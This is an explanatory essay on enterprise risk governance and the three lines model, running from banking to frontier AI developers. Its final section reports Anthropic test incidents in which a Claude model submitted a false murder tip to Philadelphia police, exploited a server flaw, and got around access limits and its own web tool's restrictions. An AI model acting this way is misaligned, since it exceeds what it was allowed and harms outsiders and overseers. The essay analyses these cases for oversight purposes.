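# Enterprise risk governance and the three lines model in AI companies

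## What enterprise risk management is and where its frameworks came from

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks under one framework, instead of leaving each department to handle its own. One part of ERM is risk governance, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines as the rules and procedures that structure decision-making, responsibility, authority and accountability for risk. A common arrangement, the three lines model, divides the work among the people who manage a risk, the people who challenge them, and independent internal auditors. These ideas developed in accounting and general management well before anyone applied them to AI.

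### The basic terms

An imaginary bakery makes sesame rolls and plain rolls on the same line. Sesame left on the belt can end up in a plain roll, and a customer with a severe allergy could die from eating it. The risk is the chance of that happening combined with how bad it would be. The inherent risk is the risk the bakery would face if it took no precautions. Its precautions, called controls, are cleaning the belt between batches, keeping separate trays and printing a warning on the bag. The residual risk is what remains after the controls. According to Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009), residual risk can contain risks nobody has identified. In the bakery's case, a flour supplier might have started milling sesame on the same equipment without the bakery knowing.

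The bakery's managers run it from day to day. The governing body, usually a board of directors, is above them. *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), makes top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing how management does it. But the directors never see the belt, and the production manager who tells them the cleaning works also has to get the rolls out by five in the morning. So the board needs assurance, which is evidence from someone independent of the production line that the controls are effective. That person might swab the belt, compare the cleaning log with the shift times, and take the results straight to the directors.

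So far this is ordinary food safety. It becomes *enterprise* risk management when the bakery considers the sesame alongside its other risks, such as an ageing oven and its reliance on a supermarket that buys half the rolls. These risks interact. A rush order from the supermarket cuts into cleaning time, so a manager who accepts it to avoid losing the contract increases the sesame risk, and neither sales nor production would necessarily notice on its own.

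Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The risks of these models are hard to manage because the same model can draft a tax letter or look for a flaw in a bank's software, and nobody can list all the uses in advance. The companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The commitments in them are mostly conditional. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model reaches a set threshold. Thirteen more developers agreed to publish such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Campos and colleagues compared the early frameworks with established risk management and found that the companies had generally neither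 built on the risk management literature nor referred to it.

### COSO and its origin in accounting fraud

In 1985 five American bodies of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsored a commission on why companies publish false accounts. Its chairman was James Treadway, a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. The Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987) put the first responsibility on top management and recommended vigilant audit committees and an internal audit function. The commissioners wrote that a company that raises money from the public takes on an obligation of public trust, and by the public they mainly meant investors. They expressly excluded violations of environmental and product safety rules because these do not necessarily make the accounts inaccurate. That boundary was sensible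 for a study of accounting fraud, but it shows that this tradition started from investors' losses.

The sponsors stayed together as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO. In *COSO at 30 Years* (2015), an SEC Historical Society conversation among people who did the work, David Landsittel recalled that several professional bodies had their own pronouncements on internal control, but there was no single benchmark. COSO hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to write one. The job took three years, though the firm had expected it to take about one.

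The resulting *Internal Control* framework of 1992 asks a company to fix its objectives under three headings: effective operations, reliable financial reporting and compliance with the law. For each of them the company then needs five components:

- a control environment, meaning the ethics and tone that its leaders set
- an assessment of what could go wrong
- control activities, such as approvals and the separation of duties
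- a flow of information to the people who need it
- monitoring of whether all this works

Richard Steinberg, who led the drafting, drew a cube on a flip chart. Its three dimensions were the objectives, the components and the parts of the business. The "COSO cube" has been in auditing textbooks since.

Larry Rittenberg, a later chairman of COSO, said in the same conversation that the framework had less effect in the 1990s than its sponsors had hoped. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 required managers to report on their internal control over financial reporting and auditors to attest to it. Companies then needed a standard for evaluating their controls, and COSO's framework was the most comprehensive one available.

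In 2004 COSO widened its scope from internal control to risk in general, with an ERM framework of eight components. The framework's philosophy was that managers maximise value by striking "an optimal balance between growth and return goals and related risks". COSO replaced it with *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), whose executive summary includes a box correcting misconceptions about the earlier version. The box explains that ERM is not a department or a checklist and is more than a list of risks, which suggests that many companies had been treating it in these ways.

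The 2017 framework has five components and twenty principles. A company that follows it first gives its board oversight of risk and decides what culture and staff it wants. It then studies its business environment, defines its risk appetite (roughly, how much risk it is willing to take), compares strategies by the risks each would bring, and sets objectives. Next, it identifies the risks to those objectives, judges their severity, ranks them, chooses responses, and considers all the risks together as one portfolio. Finally, it reviews how well this is working, watches for substantial changes, and reports on risk, culture and performance.

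COSO argues that strategies that do not fit a company's mission, or whose implications nobody thought through, destroy the most value, and that most ERM had dealt only with threats to a strategy already chosen. An AI developer that took this seriously would apply risk management to the decision to train a more capable model, as well as to the safeguards around the model.

The 2017 text is still current. COSO released a draft of a broader document, the *Corporate Governance Framework* (2025), in May of that year but withdrew it after extensive feedback and a new federal law, according to Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week. In March 2026, COSO instead issued twelve guiding principles for board oversight (COSO, 2026). In May it added a paper on moving ERM "from documentation to action", which suggests that the complaint behind the 2017 revision persists. RSM's *COSO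 issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) describes another COSO document, which applies the internal control principles to generative AI.

### ISO 31000 and its origin in Australia and New Zealand

The other main framework began as Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (1995), a 29-page standard numbered AS/NZS 4360. It set out a process that any organisation could apply to any activity: identify, analyse, assess and treat the risks, and keep monitoring. Chris Peace, in a history for safety practitioners, calls it the first published standard on risk management. The 1999 edition added a stage for communication and consultation.

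After the 2004 edition, the two countries' standards bodies decided to promote an international standard instead of revising their own again. ISO, a federation of such national bodies, set up a working group in 2005 and used AS/NZS 4360 as the first draft. According to Purdy's *ISO 31000:2009* (2010), the work took four years and seven drafts. ISO 31000 kept the process from AS/NZS 4360 but changed the definition of risk to the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad.

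A company that follows the standard works through these steps:

1. It sets the scope, the context and the criteria. That is, it decides which activities it is looking at, what surrounds them, and how much risk of what kind it will accept.
2. It identifies risks, including their sources and possible consequences.
3. It analyses them, chiefly for likelihood and consequence.
4. It evaluates them, which means comparing the results with the criteria from step 1.
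5. It treats the risks that need treatment. The company can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk with someone else through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keep it. It can even take more risk in pursuit of an opportunity.

Throughout the process, the company consults the people concerned, monitors and reviews the results, and keeps records. ISO also provides a set of principles and a management framework, which is largely about getting leaders to commit to risk management and building it into ordinary decisions.

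The 2018 revision of ISO 31000 cut the principles from eleven to eight and gave more weight to top management's role and to repeating the process as knowledge changes. BSI, the British standards body, says the revision made very few technical changes. The standard remains guidance, and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification.

ISO is preparing a third edition of *Risk management*. The German standards body DIN's project entry, also titled *Risk management*, gives October 2024 as the start of the revision. ISO opened the committee draft for comment on 7 January 2026 and closed the comment period on 1 March. The 2018 edition remains current until ISO finishes the revision.

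In 2023, ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, also published two AI-specific standards. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that both primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems for a limited task, and not the general-purpose models that frontier developers build.

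### Risk to the firm and risk to the public

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. Product safety has long had a different definition, which doesn't refer to the company's objectives. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a manual for people who draft safety standards, usually cited as Guide 51, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

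The procedure therefore differs too. Under Guide 51, the first step is to identify a product's likely users and others it affects. The next steps are to identify its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then to identify the hazards at every stage of its life and estimate the risk from each. Any risk that is not tolerable is reduced until it is, first through safer design, then through guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last because people may not follow it.

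If the bakery buys insurance against allergy claims, that is an acceptable risk treatment under ISO 31000. The bakery's residual risk falls, but a customer with an allergy is in as much danger as before. Ziosi and colleagues take their structure from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for content, and they don't count transferring or accepting risk as mitigation because neither reduces harm.

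The frameworks also differ on who decides how much risk is tolerable. ISO leaves that to the organisation's leaders. In Guide 51, the tolerable level depends on "the current values of society" as well as cost-effectiveness, and it need not be zero. Campos and colleagues argue that for AI, regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Where no regulator does so, a developer sets it implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders mostly cannot tell what the level is.

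A defender of ISO 31000 could fairly reply that objectives can be anything. The 2009 text from Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand gives health and safety and environmental goals as examples. If the bakery adopts "no customer comes to harm" as an objective, its risk management will work to protect the customer. But that protection depends on the bakery choosing the objective and keeping to it when it gets expensive. ISO asks leaders to state how they deal with conflicting objectives but doesn't specify which objective should take priority.

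Self-interest often leads a company to protect the public, because harm to the public can result in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Risks to the company and risks to the public also overlap a good deal. A thief who copies the files of a trained AI model takes one of the company's most valuable assets and may also put a dangerous tool into criminal hands, and the same security measures protect against both. Self-interest is a weaker safeguard when nobody can trace the harm to its source, or when the harm appears years later. It fails most clearly when the harm is greater than the company could pay for.

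Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Shareholders of a limited company can lose only their stake, so their expected loss is about $1 million a year. Now suppose a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the chance. It would reduce the expected damage to the public by $50 million a year and the shareholders' expected loss by half a million. A competent risk manager with accurate data who considered only the shareholders' losses would advise against buying it. The company would be managing its own risk well while leaving the public exposed, however diligently it followed steps 1 to 5, unless it had made public safety an objective in its own right or a law compelled it to act.

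ISO's risk management committee is working on *Management System to address risks and opportunities*, whose scope separately lists the risks organisations face, the risks they cause, and the risks society faces. ISO registered the project on 4 February 2026 under the number 31011. The document will provide guidance without requirements for organisations that run several ISO management systems at once.

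## The three lines model, its revision and its critics

A bank with thousands of loan officers needs a permanent arrangement for checking risks, usually the three lines model, in which the governing body sits above all three lines. The directors of a small bakery could instead hire one person to test the conveyor belt for contamination and report back to them.

### The three lines at a lending desk

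The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, has written unusually detailed guidelines on what each line should do in a bank. It calls the lines "front line units", such as a desk that lends to property developers, "independent risk management" and "internal audit".

The lending desk is the first line. It finds borrowers, makes loans and is responsible for the risk that borrowers default. Under the OCC's guidelines, the desk continuously assesses its own risks, sets written limits on its lending, stays within them, and employs enough capable people to do this work. It answers to the chief executive and the board. The staff who run the loan software and process payments are also in the first line, but the bank's lawyers usually are not. The desk may not disregard the risk function's policies, and none of its executives may supervise the risk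 function or the auditors.

The risk function is the second line. The desk knows its own loans, while the risk function looks for dangers that build up across the bank, for example when the mortgage department and the property desk would both lose money if property prices fell. It designs the bank's rules for governing risk and sets concentration limits, which cap how much the bank can have at stake with one kind of borrower. Its head, usually the chief risk officer (CRO), is one level below the chief executive and can go to the board at any time. The board or its risk committee approves the CRO's appointment, dismissal and pay.

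The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the general version of the model, leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line, even in banks where the law requires a separate second line. If the risk function took over that responsibility, a loan officer could approve any loan and leave the risk staff to deal with the consequences.

Internal audit is the third line. It keeps an inventory of the bank's material activities, decides how often to check each one, and tests whether the desk and the risk function follow the rules. It reports to the board's audit committee, which approves the audit plan and the head auditor's appointment, dismissal and pay. The auditors may not make management decisions or vouch for work they run or have recently run. If a bank also puts its head of audit in charge of ERM, the IIA wants a qualified outsider to check it.

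Suppose the desk wants to lend $200 million against an office tower that it values at $300 million. The bank's limit for commercial property is $5 billion, and it has already lent $4.9 billion. The risk function objects that the loan would break the limit and that the valuation assumes tenants on every floor. If the disagreement is significant, the risk function has to tell the chief executive and the board. If the chief executive approves the loan anyway, the risk function has to tell the board about that too. A year later, the auditors review forty loan files and find that the desk valued nine of the buildings from old rent figures. They report this to the audit committee in writing, with the root cause and a judgement on how well the desk and the risk function spotted and fixed the problem.

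The board delegates authority, allocates money and decides how much risk is acceptable, and it receives information through separate routes. The desk's managers report on how the lending is going, the CRO reports on risk, and the auditors report on whether those two accounts are reliable. The desk cannot edit the CRO's or the auditors' reports to the board.

These duties don't include a general veto. Many banks let credit officers refuse a loan, but the guidelines give the risk function only binding limits on the desk and the right to escalate concerns above it. The outcome then depends on what the board does with the information.

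### From British finance to a global standard

Nobody has established who devised the three lines model. Howard Davies, the first chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), and the risk researcher Maria Zhivitskaya discussed the question in a 2018 article. The model most likely originated in British financial services in the 1990s, though people have also credited the army, sport and quality control. The FSA was referring to it by 2003. When the IIA (2020) announced its revision, Jenitha John, who led the task force, said that organisations had been using the old version for more than two decades, which fits an origin in the 1990s.

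*The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance* (Eulerich, 2021) begins its account later, with guidance that the European associations of internal auditors and risk managers published in 2010 to help companies apply an article of an EU company law directive. By then the financial crisis had made bank regulators eager for firmer control of risk. The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, described the three lines as common industry practice in its 2011 principles on operational risk.

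The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) carried the model beyond banking. Large organisations had acquired risk managers, compliance officers, fraud investigators and auditors whose duties overlapped. The IIA's Dutch branch, in its summary of the paper, describes the result as "finger-pointing" between departments. The paper addressed this problem by giving each group a place in the model.

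Eulerich attributes the model's success to a diagram that anyone can understand and to the position it gave internal audit as first among equals. The IIA is the professional body of internal auditors, so it was promoting a model that gives its own members the most independence and the final review. That doesn't make the model wrong, but its popularity with auditors is weak evidence that it works.

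### The 2020 revision

John's working group drew on a thirty-member advisory group and public comments, according to Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one*. The new text rests on six principles:

1. Governance requires a governing body that is accountable to stakeholders, managers who act to achieve the organisation's objectives (and manage risk as they do so), and internal auditors who give independent assurance and advice.
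2. The governing body makes sure that suitable structures exist and that objectives match the "prioritized interests of stakeholders". It delegates work and resources to management and sets up internal audit.
3. Management has both first and second line roles, and an organisation may blend or separate them.
4. Internal audit gives assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective.
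5. Internal audit is independent of management. It answers to the governing body, can reach any people and data it needs, and works without interference.
6. All the roles together create and protect value when they fit with one another and with the interests of stakeholders.

The most visible change was the name, from "Three Lines of Defense" to "Three Lines Model". The IIA dropped "defense" because critics had complained that the old version was all about preventing losses. It wanted the model to also cover the risks a company takes to gain something, as COSO and ISO had already done in their frameworks. Eulerich finds the change understandable but doubts that the word had done much harm.

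The 2020 revision also brought the governing body into the model. The 2013 paper discussed the board's oversight under the heading "Before the Three Lines", but left the board outside the lines themselves. *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* (Zack, 2020) describes the 2013 diagram as showing all three lines reporting to senior management, which reported to the board, with only internal audit also reporting directly to the board. The 2020 text begins with the governing body and makes it responsible for setting the appetite for risk, overseeing how managers handle risk, and hiring and firing the head of audit. The IIA acknowledges in a footnote that the governing body is logically a line too, but left it unnumbered to avoid confusion.

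The third change, which has the largest practical effect, is that the 2020 text treats the lines as roles instead of departments, so a team or even one person can have both first and second line roles. At a small bank, the person who makes the property loans could also monitor them. The IIA allows a company to give its second line some independence through a reporting line to the board, and it notes that the law often requires this of financial institutions. But it requires only internal audit to be separate, and it states that second line roles are "never fully independent from management", because advising and challenging managers is part of managing.

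This flexibility addresses a complaint about the old model. Eulerich points out that small companies could not afford three separate functions, and that the model gave no guidance on how the functions should work together. But he finds the new text vague about which functions to combine and where each belongs. Zack's article illustrates the problem. He welcomes the revision and reads it as putting the chief compliance officer in the first line, whereas the IIA's text names that officer as an example of a second line leader. One reader commented under the article that the new version was "just blurring the lines".

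The text also doesn't specify whose interests the structure should put first. The IIA defines stakeholders as the people whose interests an organisation serves or affects, which would include someone injured in a badly built tower that the bank had financed. But the organisation's objectives have to match only the *prioritized* interests, and the IIA does not rank stakeholders' interests. A company that puts its shareholders far ahead of the public could therefore follow all six principles. ISO 31000 has the same gap because it leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation's leaders.

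### The three lines in US bank rules

The OCC's guidelines are much stricter than the IIA's text. After the 2008 crisis, the agency began telling large banks informally what it expected of their risk management, and in 2014 it turned these "heightened expectations" into written minimum standards. They apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, to smaller banks whose parent company owns such a bank, and to any other bank the OCC judges highly complex or unusually risky. A covered bank cannot combine the property desk with independent risk management. The guidelines also require at least two independent directors and a written statement of risk appetite.

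In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold to $700 billion. According to its Federal Register notice (2025), this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight and the number of banking groups from 31 to five. The OCC now considers its standards so prescriptive that only the largest and most complex banks justify the burden. It argues that other banks could then design arrangements that suit them, and that their directors would have more time for strategy and the main risks. It also asked the public whether to rescind the guidelines.

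The proposal was still not final in the autumn of 2026. A compliance vendor's guide, The Art of Service's *OCC Heightened Standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D)*, listed the $50 billion threshold as still in force on 25 September. So the three lines remain a regulatory standard for large US banks, though the banks' regulator is much less enthusiastic about them than it was.

The Federal Register's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) removed reputation from the risks that the guidelines cover, effective 9 June. The agencies said they were concerned that supervisors could use reputation to press banks into dropping customers over their politics or lawful business. As a side effect, the OCC's list no longer has a separate category that covers public anger at a bank's conduct. In a related final rule issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the OCC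 (2026) directed supervision towards material financial risks.

### The criticisms and the replies to them

In 2012, after traders at several banks had rigged the LIBOR interest rate, the UK Parliament set up a Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its 2013 report harshly criticised the three lines model. Banks had adopted the model with their regulators' encouragement, and the commission thought it had given them a false sense of security. The commission also found that responsibility was blurred and that much of the control work had become box-ticking. *Risk management and internal audit*, from the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, summarises its finding that revenue-earning staff had more status than staff in compliance, risk and audit. In the lending example, the CRO is formally entitled to object but knows that the head of the property desk earns five times as much and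 socialises with the chief executive.

The institute's British members have conceded part of this. ICAS's *Internal audit*, from the Scottish accountants' body, quotes their 2017 paper as saying the model is no "silver bullet", since much depends on the standing, scope and resources of internal audit. Defenders can also point out that the commission wanted the lines properly separated, not abandoned, with more authority for the control functions and named non-executive directors personally responsible for them.

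That reply defends the model well as an idea, but it is a weak defence for a company that offers its three lines as evidence of safety, because the banks that the parliamentary commission criticised also had three lines. The commission's remedy is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 revision. The commission found that blurred lines were part of the problem, but seven years later the IIA told organisations that they may blend two of them.

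Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) discuss a related worry, that people in each line may relax because they expect another line to catch the mistake. Three lines provide three full checks only if each examines different evidence and works as carefully as it would alone. Some invented numbers illustrate this. If each line misses one bad loan in ten, and the misses are independent, all three lines miss one in a thousand. If each line relaxes and misses three in ten, still independently, about one bad loan in 37 gets through. If the risk function and the auditors both rely on the desk's own valuation of the tower, they can't catch an error in it, and the bank is back to missing one in ten.

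Even so, Davies and Zhivitskaya did not recommend scrapping the model. Critics had found many faults in it but had not produced a convincing replacement, and a bank still has to decide who owns a risk and who checks it. Davies was chairman of Royal Bank of Scotland at the time, so he had both practical experience of the problem and a stake in the answer. Their argument is a sound reason to have the lines, but it doesn't establish how much safer they make a bank.

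Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, went further in his 2009 essay *The risk management of nothing*. He criticised ERM as a whole and saw its weaknesses as part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He argued that companies had built ERM around the audit trail. The desk files a valuation, the risk function files minutes showing that it challenged the valuation, and the auditors confirm that both documents exist. All three have done their jobs without finding out what the tower is worth. Power also thought companies treated risk appetite as a number for the board to set, when it emerges from people's values and how they behave towards one another.

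A defender of the three lines can reply that without paperwork, neither the board nor a court or regulator afterwards could learn that the chief executive overruled the CRO's objection. The records become a problem when people check them instead of the loans. An auditor who commissions a fresh valuation of ten towers leaves a much more useful audit trail than one who only checks the records.

Power also argued that ERM stops at the company's boundary and so misses how companies affect one another. Suppose twenty banks each lend up to their $5 billion limit on commercial property. Together they have lent $100 billion against similar buildings, and if they all try to sell at once, prices collapse and every limit turns out to have been too high. Each bank's three lines may have worked perfectly, but none of them was responsible for the combined effect or for the tenants and depositors it harms.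 If these structures are meant to protect the public, this gap is more serious than box-ticking, because better auditors would not close it.

The OCC argued in a 2025 notice that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of policies and documentation. It cited congressional testimony by Jeremy Newell that supervisors examine processes and neglect the risks behind them. Power would presumably agree with this criticism. But he wanted risk managers to look further beyond the company, whereas the OCC wants examiners to concentrate on what could seriously damage a bank's finances.

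### Four lines and five lines

Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto proposed a fourth line in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute. They found that risk-takers in banks' first line had the wrong incentives, that second line staff often lacked independence and expertise, and that risk assessments by internal auditors, the third line, could be inadequate and subjective. Their fourth line consists of the bank's supervisors and external auditors, who would share information regularly with internal audit.

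This addresses two problems that the three lines cannot solve alone. The chief executive can't fire the supervisor, and a supervisor who sees the books of all twenty banks can notice the $100 billion. The OCC's guidelines already do some of this, since they include procedures for telling the agency when a bank breaches its risk limits. The IIA's 2020 diagram, by contrast, shows external assurance providers in a box at the side.

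The proposal would do less to fix the incentives of the first line, which Arndorfer and Minto themselves identified as a weakness. A supervisor who relies on the bank's internal auditors will also repeat their mistakes, and a fourth line gives the other three one more group to rely on. Most importantly, the proposal requires a supervisor with the legal right to inspect the company. In an industry without one, the fourth line would consist of auditors the company hires.

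The risk consultant Tim Leech has campaigned for "five lines of assurance" instead. All five are inside the company: the working units, the specialist units such as risk and compliance, internal audit, the chief executive with the other top executives, and the board. Leech argued that the three lines of defence did not hold the people at the top sufficiently accountable. In the lending example, the chief executive pushed the loan through, but the old diagram gave the chief executive no line and no specific duty.

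Leech would also start from objectives rather than a list of risks. The bank might write down "increase property lending by a tenth" and "stay solvent if property prices fall by a third". An executive would own each objective and report how uncertain the bank is to achieve it, and the board would decide how much independent checking each report needs. The two objectives conflict, and seeing them side by side should make the board confront this before anyone values a property.

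The IIA's 2020 revision adopted part of this by giving the governing body explicit duties, and the OCC's guidelines require the risk function to report a chief executive who ignores the rules. Leech's model is still the clearest about the duties of the board and chief executive. But all five lines work for the company and serve its listed objectives, so if those don't include avoiding harm to people outside the company, nobody in the five lines has the job of raising it.

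## How the three lines would map onto an AI developer

A bank that adopts the three lines model mostly has to sort departments it already has. An AI developer has research, product, safety and legal teams, and it isn't obvious which of them correspond to a bank's lending desk or risk function. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) appears to be the first detailed proposal for sorting them, and a journal published a revised version in 2025. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, was more interested in whether the model could prevent harm to people and society than in risks to the companies themselves, such as lawsuits.

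### Schuett's proposal

Schuett distinguishes research labs from large technology companies, mainly because the large companies already have risk managers and auditors.

| Line | Research lab | Large technology company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads, the managers above them, and one executive such as the chief scientist | Product managers, the managers above them, and one executive such as the chief technology officer |
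| Second | A new risk team, or people in other teams who take on risk duties, plus legal and compliance | The existing risk team under the CRO, with AI added to its work, plus legal and compliance |
| Third | A new internal audit team, or at least one person with that job | The existing internal audit team, with some members assigned to AI |

Suppose a lab wants to train a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The research lead is responsible for the risk that criminals will use it. The lead checks lists of known risks and past incidents, estimates how likely and how bad the misuse could be, and reduces the risk, for instance by letting customers reach the model only through the lab's own servers. Schuett gives one executive final responsibility, thinking that splitting it between two would dilute it.

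The risk team supplies expertise that the research lead lacks, drafts policies and challenges the lead's conclusions. The auditors then check the work of both. They might hire a red team to attack a system and find its weaknesses, or they might look for ways around a policy that people say they follow. Schuett also wants them to assess whether the three lines are working.

An AI developer's lawyers belong to the first line if they are responsible for making sure the company complies with the law, and to the second if they only write legal opinions.

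Safety researchers are harder to place in the three lines. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second line duties, but suggests companies avoid this because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This is awkward because the teams often know more than anyone else in the company about what a model could do.

Schuett expects several benefits from the model. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a risk, and a clear assignment of duties exposes such gaps. Some safeguards seem sound but fail in practice, and auditors whose main job is to test them should find some of the failures. Schuett considers this one of the best arguments for the model. Directors, who mostly work part-time and depend on executives for information, also gain an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. He is much less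 convinced that the model would help with hiring or reputation.

He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, so he argues from what seems plausible. He adds that evidence from banks might not apply anyway, because AI companies do more research and their products create a broader range of risks. He thinks how a company sets up the lines probably matters most, and he accepts that auditors in other industries have a reputation for arriving too late or siding with management. Like the British auditors' institute, he concludes that the model is not a complete solution.

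One of his observations is a bigger problem for the proposal than he acknowledges. He found that risk teams at large technology companies mostly deal with business risks, such as litigation and damage to reputation. If a company simply adds AI to such a team's duties, it will have a second line on paper, but the team may treat a dangerous model as a source of bad publicity and continue to protect the firm.

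### Culture and transparency

Campos and colleagues divide risk governance into six parts. Four correspond closely to the three lines and the board, though they also want senior managers to follow go/no-go rules for their decisions and external auditors to supplement the internal ones.

The remaining parts are culture and transparency. Campos and colleagues say that people several levels below senior management create and notice many of the risks, while managers at every level have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news. An engineer may know that a test environment is leaking, but by the time the news has passed through four managers, the executive hears that testing is on schedule. The CRO's separate route to the board doesn't help if the CRO hears the same version. Campos and colleagues therefore want staff to be able to report problems anonymously and without retaliation,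 and the company's leaders to set the tone.

For transparency, they recommend that developers disclose the risks their products pose to society, describe their governance and report incidents to regulators or industry bodies. This is the only one of the six parts aimed at people outside the company. A developer could do well on the other five and still leave the public unable to judge whether it manages risk adequately.

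### How far companies had gone by the end of 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns these recommendations into 65 weighted criteria and scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against them. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% in governance. That was the largest gap in any of the four areas. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

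The scores for individual roles show where the second and third lines were missing. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described something close to that role in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

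These scores rate documents, which may not match what a company does. A company might have a strong risk team that its framework never mentions, or describe a good one that nobody listens to. A zero for internal audit means that the company has made no public commitment to use auditors on catastrophic risk. It may still employ them, since Schuett found in 2022 that the large technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function. The scoring also involves judgement, and it measures only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

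The raters were also not neutral about the framework they used. They worked at SaferAI, which produced this framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of them had helped write it. Readers who think AI companies shouldn't imitate banks and airlines will give the percentages less weight. The ratings also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy, so Anthropic's score is for an older document.

Still, the 75% figure is useful because it comes from commitments that competitors had already put in writing. A company can't easily argue that a commitment is impractical when a rival has made it. The figure is weaker evidence that one company could carry out all of the commitments at once, since none had tried.

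### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

During an Anthropic test on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about one of the killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

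Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). *Investigating unintended model actions* describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had informed each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

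Suppose a developer with all three lines fully staffed had run the same test.

The team that designed the test is the first line, and it could have seen the problem before 18 July. Many web pages contain forms, and some go to police forces or hospitals. A simple control would let the model fill in a form but not submit it. If the team had overlooked the problem, it should have found the submission in its logs within a day or so.

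People cannot do that checking by hand. In its earlier investigation of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One person reading a transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years. The first line therefore needs software that flags suspicious actions, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from about the start of September, describes such a tool. When it detects a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. But a tool built to that description could easily miss a false tip, because a model that submits one through a form on a page it was told to use isn't escaping from anything.

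The risk function, as the second line, should have looked across teams. Well before July it could have listed every test that gave a model live web access and set one rule for submitting forms. It could also have noticed a concentration of risk among suppliers, the kind of pattern a bank's risk function would look for in its loans. In the cybersecurity tests, four models reached the open internet by mistake, and The Next Web reports that the same outside partner had built all the evaluations in which this happened.

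By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the first of those cybersecurity incidents, a risk function had a clear reason to ask what else models had been doing on real websites. Anthropic later did ask, and *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the order of its review. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, and later widened to tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In those tests, reviewers looked for severe incidents first, found none, and only then searched for milder ones.

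Looking for the worst cases first is sensible, but which cases are worst depends on whose harm counts. Anthropic considered these behaviours much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than the cybersecurity incidents. A false murder tip is minor from that perspective but matters more to a detective or a victim's family. A second line with a duty to the public would have run a separate, faster search for outsiders the company needed to warn.

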